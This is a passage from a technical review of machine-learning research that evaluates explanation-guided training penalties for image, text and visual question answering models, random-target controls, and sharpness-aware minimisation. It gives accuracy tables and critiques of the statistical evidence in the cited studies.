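In a natural shift, researchers don't plant the misleading features, so a penalty may suppress harmless features and leave the misleading ones in place. In *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 on about 25,000 COCO photographs of ten kinds of object. They tested it on six other types of image: computer graphics, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches.

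Their method uses an outline of each object but adds no penalty to the loss. In every fifth epoch, the training program computes a Grad-CAM map, an attribution that shows which regions of the image raised the score of the correct class. If the map's strongest point lies on the object, the program keeps the activations wherever the map is above zero. Otherwise, it keeps only the activations inside the outline and sets the rest to zero. This trains the network to recognise objects with the background removed, which could help even if the attributions were of little use.

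Over three runs, same-source accuracy averaged 62.04% with the method and 61.87% without it. Accuracy rose on all six shifted tests, by an average of 2.56% relative to ordinary training, or about 1.3 percentage points, since accuracy on those tests averaged about 51%. The researchers used the same six test sets to compare different intervals for applying the method. Applying it every tenth or fifteenth epoch would have reduced the gain by about a third to a half. They advise against applying it all the time, because a network that never uses context does worse on both the original and the new types of image.

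Hong and colleagues' method, ALIGN, needs no human outlines. It trains a small second network, the masker, to mark the useful part of each image. The masker's loss is low when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability from the marked part alone but not from the rest. The loss is also lower for small, smooth masks. The classifier then receives a penalty if its Grad-CAM map differs from the mask. At test time the classifier, a ResNet-18, runs without the masker, so its predictions do not benefit from a larger network.

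Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs with the same five classes. They trained on each collection in turn and tested on the other three, giving 12 tests. ALIGN averaged 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training. It did better on eight tests and worse on four, with differences ranging from a gain of 6.6 points to a loss of 7.6. With one figure per test and no error bars, it's hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance. The three other explanation-guided methods, which also used no human masks, averaged 63.4%, 60.5% and 64.2%, all below ordinary training.

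ALIGN raised accuracy in six of eight cases on same-source data. The average gain was 0.7 points on the four VLCS collections and 2.1 points on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four locations. Accuracy fell by 3.9 points at one of those locations.

The penalty may not be responsible for all of ALIGN's gain, because the classifier also trains on blends of two images from the same class. Hong and colleagues list results for a version without the penalty, but all 32 figures are identical to those of DRE, a rival method, so they don't appear to come from a separate experiment. The researchers give no results for this version on the shifted tests.

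### Natural shifts in text

Joshi and colleagues trained their model on short film reviews and tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews. For their later experiments, they chose the version of the penalty that did best on validation data from the same source as the training data, so results on the other three sets did not influence the choice. That version raised accuracy from 90.7% to 92.0% on the Amazon reviews, from 92.1% to 94.6% on the Yelp reviews, and from 89.8% to 95.5% on the long film reviews.

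They describe gains of this kind as significant, but applying their test to the published averages and spreads gives p-values of about 0.12 to 0.15 for these three gains. On the long film reviews, the ordinary model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs, compared with 1.3 for the penalised model. One poor run out of three could account for most of the difference. If more runs confirmed that the penalised model's accuracy varies less, that reliability would itself be a benefit.

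In the sentence-pair task, the researchers trained the model on image captions and tested it on MNLI, a dataset with many kinds of writing. The chosen penalty raised F1 from 46.2% to 52.4%, and the best version reached 55.3%. The researchers also used contrast sets, in which people make small edits to a text that change its correct label. A model passes only if it labels the original and all its edited versions correctly. On film reviews, the chosen penalty raised the pass rate from 73.9% to 81.5%, a larger gain relative to the variation between runs.

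The choice of attribution method mattered as much as whether to use a penalty. One version, which used attributions from a separately trained extractor, lowered accuracy on the long film reviews to 74.7%. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this extractor did badly because they had not trained it to reflect how the model makes its decisions.

### The effects side by side

The table gives the change from ordinary training in percentage points. For Joshi and colleagues, it uses the version of the penalty chosen on validation data.

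| Study and task | Same-source data | Shifted data | Runs per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, everyday photographs | usually a loss; best F1 gain 1.4 | not tested | single runs |
| Rao and colleagues, birds, ResNet-50, last layer | +0.1 and −0.7 | +16.5 and +7.0 | 4, baseline 2 |
| Joshi and colleagues, reviews | −0.1 | +1.3, +2.5 and +5.7 | 3 |
| Joshi and colleagues, pairs of sentences | +2.6 (F1) | +6.3 (F1) | 3 |
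| Zunino and colleagues, photographs to other images | +0.2 | about +1.3 | 3 |
| Hong and colleagues, VLCS | +0.7 | +1.3 | one figure given |
| Apicella and colleagues, larger network | +0.2 to +4.7 | not tested | one figure given |

In studies that tested on both same-source and shifted data, the average gain from explanation penalties was larger on shifted data. The difference is greatest when someone has planted a shortcut and the annotation shows the network what to use instead. On natural shifts, most gains are between one and six points, and many could be due to chance. On same-source data, penalties that only change what a network attends to have brought little or no benefit in most tests. The models in these comparisons were small by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about how such penalties would affect the largest models.

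### How much annotation the gains require

Boxes on 1% of the bird images were enough to reduce reliance on a planted shortcut. On VOC, boxes on 25 images raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. Rao and colleagues increased λ about a hundredfold to make so few boxes effective. The boxes can also be imprecise. Enlarging them by 50% made almost no difference with the Energy loss, but it weakened a penalty that encouraged attributions to fill the whole box. Annotating 10% of the images improved localisation about as much as annotating all of them.

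For text, a general word list can replace marks on individual examples. Joshi and colleagues treated words from two published lists of emotionally charged language as the important words in every review. With the same form of penalty, accuracy on the three shifted review datasets averaged 94.0%, the same as with marks on every training example and about three points above ordinary training. The list did less well on artificial sentences that test specific skills, such as recognising that a name doesn't affect the sentiment.

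Marking more reviews did not always improve accuracy. Ordinary training averaged 90.9% on the three shifted datasets. When the researchers marked a random 5% of the reviews, the average was 92.4%. It was 89.0% with 15% marked, 90.6% with 50% and 94.0% with all of them. Choosing the reviews where the model's highest attribution scores were lowest worked better, and accuracy reached 94.4% with 5% marked. But it again fell as the share rose to 50%. Joshi and colleagues call this counterintuitive. If the information in the marks produced the gain, more marks should normally have helped, unless variation between runs hid the trend.

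Joshi and colleagues compared marking the important words in already labelled reviews with spending the same annotators' time on labelling new ones. They estimated that marking a review took 110 seconds and labelling a new one took 141 seconds. They report that when they started with 1,000 labelled reviews, 30 minutes of marking (16 reviews) helped about as much on unseen datasets as 24 hours of labelling (615 reviews).

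That ratio is probably too favourable to marking. In the contrast-set results, adding only four labelled reviews to the original 1,000 lowered the share of passes from 71.8% to 68.2%. Four reviews are unlikely to have caused that drop, so differences of a few points in this experiment may be due to chance. With 48 hours, new labels raised the share of passes to 77.1%, compared with 73.4% for marks alone. Giving new reviews both labels and marks produced the best result, 78.7%. Joshi and colleagues recommend marking existing examples when time is short and labelling new ones when there is more time.

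### How proponents explain the mixed results

Rao and colleagues argue that a penalty on the background need not improve accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data, because the misleading features are still present and useful there. The penalty also removes legitimate context, which makes the task harder. This argument accounts for the losses on VOC and COCO, and it implies that a penalty should help more when context becomes less reliable. The results on Waterbirds fit that prediction.

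Joshi and colleagues attribute the mixed results in earlier work partly to testing on the wrong data. In their own experiments, different penalties scored almost the same on data from the same source as the training data, but their scores on unseen datasets differed widely. These differences are useful for choosing a method only if they are repeatable, and three runs are too few to establish that when accuracy varies by several points from run to run.

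Zunino and colleagues count unchanged accuracy on same-source images as a success, because their networks locate objects better and people usually preferred the networks' explanations. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) treats better interpretability and better generalisation as separate goals for this kind of research. The networks of Zunino and colleagues were more interpretable on photographs like those in the training set, and generalised slightly better to other types of image.

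Hong and colleagues blame poor masks. To support this, they blurred the parts of test images outside a mask and compared their own masks with those from Segment Anything, a general model for outlining objects. All five classifiers they tested were more accurate with their own masks. But the model that made those masks had learned to preserve whatever makes a classifier confident of the correct class. This gave it an advantage in the test, so the result is weak evidence that its masks are better for training.

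In their training experiment, accuracy on same-source data averaged 84.2% over the eight datasets with the learned masks, 82.1% with masks from Segment Anything, and 82.8% with ordinary training. Masks based only on pixel brightness gave 82.4%. Poor masks can therefore cancel the benefit of a penalty, but the small difference in accuracy between object outlines and pixel brightness also raises doubts about how much a mask's content matters.

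## Is it the content of the explanation that helps?

If adding a penalty based on an explanation improves accuracy over ordinary training, the explanation may not be the reason, because a penalty has side effects that can raise accuracy on their own. Researchers still use ordinary training as the baseline. For example, *Learning To Focus* (2026) uses anatomy to guide a classifier's attention, then compares the classifier's accuracy on corrupted chest X-rays with that of networks trained with the ordinary loss alone.

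### What a random target controls for

A random-explanation control adds a third network, which has the same penalty but a meaningless target. The gain in test accuracy then divides into two parts:

gain over ordinary training = (meaningful target − random target) + (random target − no penalty)

Only the difference between the scores with human masks and with random masks depends on what the explanation contains. Suppose ordinary training scores 70%, training with a penalty based on human masks scores 75%, and the same penalty with random masks scores 74%. The content of the human masks then accounts for only one of the five points gained.

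Comparing human masks with random masks can also mislead. Suppose ordinary training scores 70%, training with human masks 71%, and training with random masks 66%. Most of the five-point difference between the masks comes from the harm done by the random ones, and a plain regulariser might have produced the one-point gain over ordinary training. To show that its content helps, an explanation therefore has to beat both a random target and a regulariser with no target.

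A network can memorise a random mask that stays the same for each image throughout training, but not one that changes every epoch. An inverted mask, which marks the relevant parts as irrelevant, tests whether wrong information does harm. Researchers should tune λ separately for each target, because the same λ may restrain the network more with one mask than with another.

Of the methods described earlier, Erion and colleagues' gene prior passed a control of this kind, and X-SHIELD did not.

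### Random cues in visual question answering

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) applied the control to networks that answer questions about images. Such networks often guess from the wording of the question. The VQA-CPv2 dataset reveals this guessing because answer frequencies differ between its training and test sets. For example, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set, so a network that has learned to guess "no" does badly.

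The researchers tested two methods, HINT and SCR, which were supposed to make a network rely on the right parts of the image. Both measure how sensitive an answer a is to each image region i:

S(a, i) = sum of the components of ∂P(a)/∂v_i

Here P(a) is the probability of the answer and v_i is the list of numbers that describes the region. HINT penalises the network if this score ranks the regions differently from people's attention maps. SCR penalises the network if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. SCR also penalises it if the region that matters most for the correct answer matters even more for a wrong one.

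Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned UpDn, an already trained network, with each method. They then repeated the fine-tuning with irrelevant cues, made by reversing the human importance scores, and with random scores between 0 and 1. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs.

| Cues | HINT, all questions | SCR, all questions | SCR, yes/no questions | SCR, "other" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
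| No fine-tuning | 40.1% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 47.2% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 70.3% | 48.0% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 73.4% | 46.4% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 74.7% | 45.1% |
| Random, new every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% | 74.7% | 45.1% |

HINT gained 8.1 points with human cues and 8.0 with random ones. The differences between the kinds of cue were not statistically significant, and each method's averages with different cues were within 0.2 points of one another.

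Almost all of the improvement was on yes/no questions. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR, and Shrestha and colleagues argue that fitting the training data less closely made the models less prone to guessing "no". Results on VQAv2, which lacks the deliberate change in answer frequencies, support their argument. Guessing from the wording still works on that dataset, and both methods lowered accuracy there from 64.4% to 61.3%.

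If the benefit comes from fitting the training data less well, a method without any cues should work too. The researchers tried this loss:

L = BCE(P, correct answers) + λ BCE(P, 0)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, which the network makes here for every possible answer. The second term pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. When the researchers applied it to a fixed 1% of the training questions, test accuracy was 48.9%, about the same as with HINT and SCR. If the network minimised this loss completely, it would divide every score by 1 + λ and still choose the same answers. The benefit therefore probably comes from how fine-tuning disturbs the network before it reaches that point.

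The breakdown by question type also shows why beating a random target is not enough evidence that an explanation's content helps. On "other" questions, SCR scored 2.9 points higher with human cues than with random ones. But the regulariser without cues scored 47.8%, almost the same as SCR with human cues, so most of the difference arose because the random cues lowered the score.

The human cues also had little effect on which image regions the network relied on. HINT raised the rank correlation between the network's sensitivity to each region and human attention only from 0.01 to 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement. In 70% of the network's correct answers, the region it was most sensitive to was not among the three most relevant ones. The experiment shows that HINT's gain did not come from relying on the right regions, but it does not show whether a network that did rely on them would have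 done better.

### Human targets that beat random ones

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, responded to this result with a method that depends more on the content of the human marks. It adds four terms to the loss:

- Sufficiency: the network should answer correctly from the important regions alone.
- Uncertainty: it should be as unsure as possible when only unimportant regions are visible.
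- Invariance: its attributions on unimportant regions should be zero.
- Alignment: its attributions should resemble the human marks.

The table gives accuracy on tests with shifted answer frequencies. LXMERT is a larger network than UpDn. In the "random hiding" column, the network receives no explanations and also trains on images with random regions hidden. The hidden regions change throughout training.

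| Network and data | No penalty | Random hiding | VisFIS, human targets | VisFIS, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, CLEVR-XAI (artificial scenes) | 36.8% | 39.1% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| UpDn, GQA (photographs) | 31.8% | 31.7% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| UpDn, VQA-HAT (photographs) | 28.8% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 27.5% |
| LXMERT, CLEVR-XAI | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.8% | 71.8% |

Human targets beat every alternative in all four rows. They also did so on same-source data, where they beat the better of the two methods without explanations by 0.5 to 3.0 points. This is strong evidence that the content of a target can matter. However, the 10.5-point gap between human and random targets on CLEVR-XAI exaggerates the value of that content. The random marks stayed the same throughout training, so the sufficiency term often required the network to answer when the relevant object was hidden, which teaches it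 to guess. The 4.7-point gain over random hiding is a fairer estimate.

Ying and colleagues also randomised the target of one term at a time on CLEVR-XAI. Accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% with a random target for sufficiency, to 39.6% for alignment, and to 41.9% for uncertainty. With a random target for invariance, it was 44.2%, slightly higher than with the human target. The invariance term closely resembles the penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced, and here it worked just as well on random regions as on irrelevant ones. Content mattered most for sufficiency, which trains the network on partly hidden images and uses no attributions, but it also mattered for alignment, which does use them.

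The quality of the human cues may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier study. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that these networks receive the image only as descriptions from an object detector, which misses or misidentifies many objects. In the GQA experiments, only 30% of the training questions came with all the information needed to answer them. Researchers also usually choose the "important" objects by position alone, which marked an average of 5.4 objects per question. Only 2.6 of those also matched the relevant object's name and attributes.

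To correct this, Reich and Schultz added the missing information to the training inputs and marked only the objects that matched. They tested on questions that had complete information and whose answer frequencies differed from those in training. With the usual inputs and marks, VisFIS raised UpDn's accuracy by 1.7 points, from 55.9% to 57.6%. With complete inputs, it gained 3.9 points from marks based on position and 6.3 from the more accurate marks, relative to training on the same inputs without marks. HINT gained only 1.6 points from the accurate marks. These comparisons include no random cues, but if the content of the marks matters, more accurate marks should produce a larger gain, as they did for VisFIS. On VQA-HAT, whose questions are less tied to specific objects, the corrections did not consistently help.

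In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded where people looked while they operated a robot by remote control, then trained the robot's network to direct its attention to the same places. Average success over 18 real tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. The researchers report that real gaze provided better targets for attention than generic rules did. Attention weights are part of the network's calculation, so changing them affects its decisions more directly than changing a gradient computed afterwards.

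All these targets concern individual decisions. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies a similar control to a diagnosis of learning. The researchers assign random labels to the training images and measure how well the network can learn them, which indicates how much it memorises. They then add a regulariser that discourages memorisation. The regulariser improved test accuracy on ImageNet, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the random labels every epoch, so that the network could not learn them and they could not be used to measure memorisation. The regulariser's other effects on the network remained, so they probably did not cause the improvement.

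The positive and negative results differ in the type of failure involved. Almost any disturbance can weaken a habit of guessing "no", but finding the object a question refers to requires specific information. The methods also use the target differently in training: HINT and SCR adjust sensitivities, while VisFIS also requires particular answers when parts of the image are missing. Inaccurate cues narrow the gap between human and random targets, but they can't fully explain the different results, because VisFIS beat random targets even with the imprecise attention maps of VQA-HAT. The studies changed several of these factors at once, so they don't show how much each one matters.

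### Better-placed attributions and better generalisation

Even when the content of a target matters, it may not help by moving the model's attributions closer to the target. VisFIS raised accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test by seven points over ordinary training, but the rank correlation between its attributions and the human marks was 0.23, down from 0.29 with ordinary training.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, studied this relationship directly. They began with artificial images whose class depended on whether they contained one or two crosses. The position of a small box, in one of the lower corners, also revealed the class, but the positions were reversed in the test set. Ordinary training produced an AUC of 0, meaning the network ranked every pair of images from different classes the wrong way round.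 The penalties moved attributions away from the box and improved generalisation. Networks whose attributions overlapped more with the crosses had higher AUCs.

This relationship disappeared on two datasets of real X-rays. One was for detecting enlarged hearts. In its training set, 90% of the sick patients came from one source of X-rays and 10% from another, and the test set reversed the proportions. The other was for detecting pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The heart masks covered everything except the edges of the image, while the pneumonia masks were boxes drawn around signs of disease.

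Besides the penalty of Ross and colleagues, the researchers tested four methods:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask.
- ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal activations for the original image and the shuffled one.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those activations apart, and the classifier to prevent it.
- GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask.

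The table gives averages over ten runs with the shortcut reversed. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and the strongest attributions, divided by their combined area. The attributions here come from integrated gradients.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
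| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the heart images, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap, but masked training had the highest AUC with much less overlap. On the pneumonia images, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its attributions moved further from the boxes. The same happened with attributions measured by input gradients or by hiding parts of the image. Without a shift between training and test data, ActDiff lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia.

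The pneumonia overlaps are so low that they may be weak evidence about quality. If a box covers a tenth of the image, attributions placed at random would have an overlap of about 0.05. Viviano and colleagues also acknowledge that a mask cannot remove misleading features inside it, and that they tested only small medical datasets with large shifts. They did not compare expert masks with random ones, so their results concern where attributions fall, not whether the masks' content helps. A doctor who sees attributions in the expected place still has little reason to conclude that the network will generalise.

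### Why a meaningful target may bring no gain

When a meaningful target does no better than a random one, the attribution may not reflect what the network uses. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a basic test in which researchers replace a network's learned weights with random ones. The explanation should change, but for several attribution methods it did not perceptibly do so. *Deep learning saliency maps do not accurately highlight diagnostically relevant regions* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) reports a related problem in medical imaging. If an attribution does not reflect what the network uses, there is little reason to expect a penalty on it to affect the right part of the network.

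Ying and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. They called an attribution faithful if keeping only the highest-scoring regions preserved the network's confidence, or if removing them reduced it. When attributions were faithful, the network was right about 90% of the time if they closely matched the human marks and about 12.5% of the time if they matched poorly. When attributions were unfaithful, the match had almost no relationship with accuracy. This is a correlation, so it does not show that improving the match would make the answers correct.

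Another possibility is that the attribution was accurate at first, but the penalty changed the attribution without changing the decision. Attributions can change while outputs hardly do, and gradient descent will change them this way if that is the easiest way to lower the penalty. The network then appears to ignore the shortcut but still depends on it.

Alternatively, the target may carry no information that the data lacked. If the training images already show that a patch is useless, a mask over the patch adds nothing. This could explain why GradMask only raised AUC from 0.93 to 0.94 on heart X-rays when hospital and disease were unrelated, even though the overlap between masks and input gradients rose from 0.48 to 0.55. But a penalty that moved attributions without changing decisions would produce the same numbers, so we can't tell which explanation is right from accuracy and attributions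 alone.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To separate them, researchers need to know what the network relies on without consulting its attributions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made this possible in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by adding artificial signals to training images and obtaining networks that verifiably relied on them. A similar experiment could add a coloured patch to each photograph, away from the object, and measure reliance by counting how many predictions change when the patch is changed in held-out images.

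Researchers would prepare several training sets in which the patch agrees with the label at different rates, from chance to always. They would first train networks without a penalty and check whether attributions on the patch rise and fall with the number of changed predictions. On each set they would then compare accurate masks with random masks of the same size, both fixed and redrawn, and with weight decay. Each method would get the same number of tuning runs, and a separate shifted validation set would determine λ. The possible causes of a null result predict different measurements:

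| Cause of the null result | Without a penalty, do attributions track reliance on the patch? | Attribution on the patch after the penalty | Predictions that change with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution does not reflect what the network uses | No | Falls | Many, before and after the penalty |
| Penalty moves the attribution but not the decision | Yes | Falls | Many, before and after the penalty |
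| Mask adds no information | Yes | Low from the start | Few, even before the penalty |

If the attribution on the patch stays high despite the penalty, training has failed to impose the target, so the result can't show whether the target's content helps. A mask that adds no information when the patch is unrelated to the label should still help when the patch always agrees with the label, as in the earlier example with two features. If accuracy has a standard deviation of one point between runs, detecting a one-point difference between accurate and random masks with 80% probability takes about 16 runs of each.

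## Do networks generalise better when trained to reach flat minima, and why?

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is the best-known attempt to turn an explanation of why networks generalise into a training method. It is based on the claim that a network generalises worse if small changes to its weights would steeply raise its training loss. Unlike most explanation penalties, SAM does not require a judgement about which parts of an input should matter.

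### Large batches and sharp minima

A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the training loss. Its sharpness is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from it. One measure of sharpness is the largest curvature, which is the second derivative of the loss in the direction where it bends most. Another is the trace, which is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each weight. A third is the largest rise in loss within a small region around the minimum.

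Two common arguments favour flat minima. The first is that the loss on new data resembles a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and a small shift increases the loss only slightly where it is flat. The second is that weights at a flat minimum need fewer digits of precision, so the network has a simpler description, and simpler models tend to generalise better.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used sharpness to investigate why networks trained with large minibatches often did worse on new data. Large minibatches are useful because they let many processors share the work of each training step. The researchers trained six networks with minibatches of 256 examples and again with minibatches containing 10% of the training set. They measured sharpness by letting each weight w change by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1) and searching for the largest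 rise in loss, expressed as a percentage of one plus the original loss. The table gives averages over five runs. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Network and data | Test accuracy: small / large batch | Sharpness: small / large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0% / 97.8% | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% / 59.5% | 1.4 / 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% / 77.3% | 28.6 / 707 |
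| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% / 87.3% | 8.7 / 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% / 46.5% | 29.9 / 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% / 57.8% | 12.8 / 422 |

Every network reached at least 98% accuracy on its training data, so the large-batch networks had not failed to learn. Keskar and colleagues suggest that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow valleys until they reach a wide one. Large-batch gradients are less noisy, so the weights stay in the first valley they enter.

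Large batches led to sharper minima and lower accuracy in all six cases, but a larger increase in sharpness did not always mean a larger loss of accuracy. On handwritten digits, sharpness rose by a factor of about 170 and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. In the deep CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rose by a factor of about 33 and accuracy fell by 5.3 points. Keskar and colleagues also tried to repair large-batch training with data augmentation and other methods. In these preliminary tests, accuracy partly recovered although the minima remained relatively sharp, so something other than flatness must have produced the recovery.

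A rival explanation is that large-batch training loses accuracy because it makes fewer weight updates. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one epoch contains about 195 updates with minibatches of 256 and only 10 with minibatches of 5,000. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), researchers who hold this view found that the drop in accuracy disappears if the number of updates is adjusted. Keskar and colleagues trained until the loss stopped improving, so if this explanation is right, extra updates must help even after a network fits its training data. According to *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), small-batch training also moves the weights farther from their starting point. Batch size therefore affects the number of updates and how far the weights move, as well as sharpness.

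### The same network with different sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the sharpness but leaves every output unchanged.

Take a network that multiplies its input by a positive weight a, passes the result through a ReLU unit, and multiplies by b. If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the squared error is

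L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1. At those points, the curvature is zero along the valley and 2(a² + b²) across it. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well. But their largest curvatures are 4 and 200.02. Moving the weights a distance of 0.1 in the worst direction raises the loss to about 0.02 from the first point and about 1.0 from the second.

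Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with some curvature in a ReLU network can be made arbitrarily sharp by changing the weights without changing the function the network computes. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't distinguish between minima either, since that volume is infinite for every minimum they consider. Their argument also applies to the main measure that Keskar and colleagues used, but they could not extend it to a second version, which searches only a random subset of directions.

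Dinh and colleagues show that sharp networks can generalise well, but not that training finds such networks. They accept that the flatter minima found by standard training have tended to generalise better. They conclude that a measure of flatness means little without specifying how the network represents its function.

One reply is to measure changes in proportion to each weight. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested this "adaptive sharpness", mostly in the form

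largest value of L(w + δ) − L(w), with |δ_i| ≤ ρ|w_i| for every weight i

where ρ is a small fraction. In the example, increasing both weights by 1% raises ab to 1.0201 from either point, so the loss rises by the same amount. The largest curvature, rescaled in the same way, is 4 at both points. Adaptive sharpness therefore answers the objection about moving scale from one layer to another.

This measure of sharpness still depends on the overall scale of a classifier's outputs. If a network already labels every training example correctly, multiplying its outputs by a constant greater than 1 makes it more confident, which lowers both its loss and its sharpness without changing any predicted label. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also tested a version of the measure that first divides the outputs by their spread.

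### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, begin with a bound on the loss on new data. With high probability, and under some technical conditions,

loss on new data ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²)

Here L is the training loss, ε is any change of length at most ρ to the weights, and h is a function that grows with the size of the weights. The first term is the highest training loss near w. Foret and colleagues minimise this term and replace h with ordinary weight decay. The bound motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that a flatter network is better, because a bound can be far above the true loss. For example, both terms are larger at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), although the two networks are identical.

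Finding the exact worst point near w would take too long, so SAM approximates it. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g = ∇L(w) on a minibatch.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ε, where ε = ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point, on the same minibatch.
4. Return to w and apply the second gradient: w ← w − η∇L(w + ε).

The second gradient requires another forward and backward pass, so each update takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. The exact derivative has another term because ε depends on w, but SAM leaves it out.

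In the example with two weights, suppose training has reached (10, 0.11), slightly off the valley floor. The ordinary gradient there is (0.022, 2.0). With ρ = 0.05, SAM first moves uphill to about (10.001, 0.160), where the gradient is (0.19, 12.0), and then uses that gradient to update the weights from (10, 0.11). With very small steps, ordinary gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant, so the weights stay unequal. The SAM update decreases a² − b², because its gradient is larger in a, relative to b, than the ordinary gradient. Repeated updates move the weights along the valley from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1).

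### How much accuracy improves

Foret and colleagues compared SAM with ordinary training for several kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. SAM had the lower test error in all 30 comparisons. For a wide ResNet with simple data augmentation and 1,800 epochs of training, error fell from 3.5% to 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.1% to 16.3% on CIFAR-100. The gain was smallest for a network that already had strong regularisation and augmentation, whose error on CIFAR-100 fell from 10.6% to 10.3%.

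These comparisons are fairer than most of those for explanation penalties. The researchers trained the ordinary networks for the normal number of epochs and for twice as many, to match SAM's computation, and kept the better result. They chose ρ from six values using part of the training set, and averaged five runs. They also checked that their ordinary networks did at least as well as those in earlier papers.

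On ImageNet, the table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified after 100, 200 and 400 epochs.

| Network | Ordinary training: 100 / 200 / 400 epochs | SAM: 100 / 200 / 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.9 / 22.3 / 22.3 | 22.5 / 21.4 / 20.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 21.2 / 20.9 / 22.3 | 20.2 / 19.4 / 19.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 20.4 / 20.3 / 20.9 | 19.2 / 18.5 / 18.4 |

An epoch of SAM takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary epoch, so 200 epochs of SAM should be compared with the best result from up to 400 ordinary epochs. On that comparison, SAM lowers error by 0.9 percentage points for ResNet-50, 1.5 for ResNet-101 and 1.8 for ResNet-152. With half as much computation, ResNet-50 has slightly lower error without SAM (22.3% against 22.5%), but the deeper networks still benefit. SAM helps most when a large network makes many passes over the same images, which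 is when ordinary training starts to overfit.

SAM also improved fine-tuning. When Foret and colleagues adapted two EfficientNet classifiers to nine datasets each, SAM lowered the error in all 18 cases, though some of the differences were very small. SAM helped most when some of the training labels were wrong. With 40% label noise in the CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy on the correctly labelled test set was 68.8% with ordinary training and 93.4% with SAM. Mixup, an existing method that trains on blends of two images, reached 90.0%. With 80% noise, SAM's advantage over ordinary training grew to more than 50 points.

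These results are good evidence that SAM improves generalisation in image classification. SAM also reduces curvature, as intended. In one CIFAR-10 network, the largest curvature at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. But the lower curvature may not be what improved accuracy.

### Predicting generalisation and controlling it

In the study of more than 10,000 image classifiers described earlier, Jiang and colleagues found that measures based on sharpness predicted the generalisation gap best overall. But a setting such as batch size could affect sharpness and the gap separately. Sharpness could then predict the gap even if lowering sharpness in some other way would not improve generalisation.

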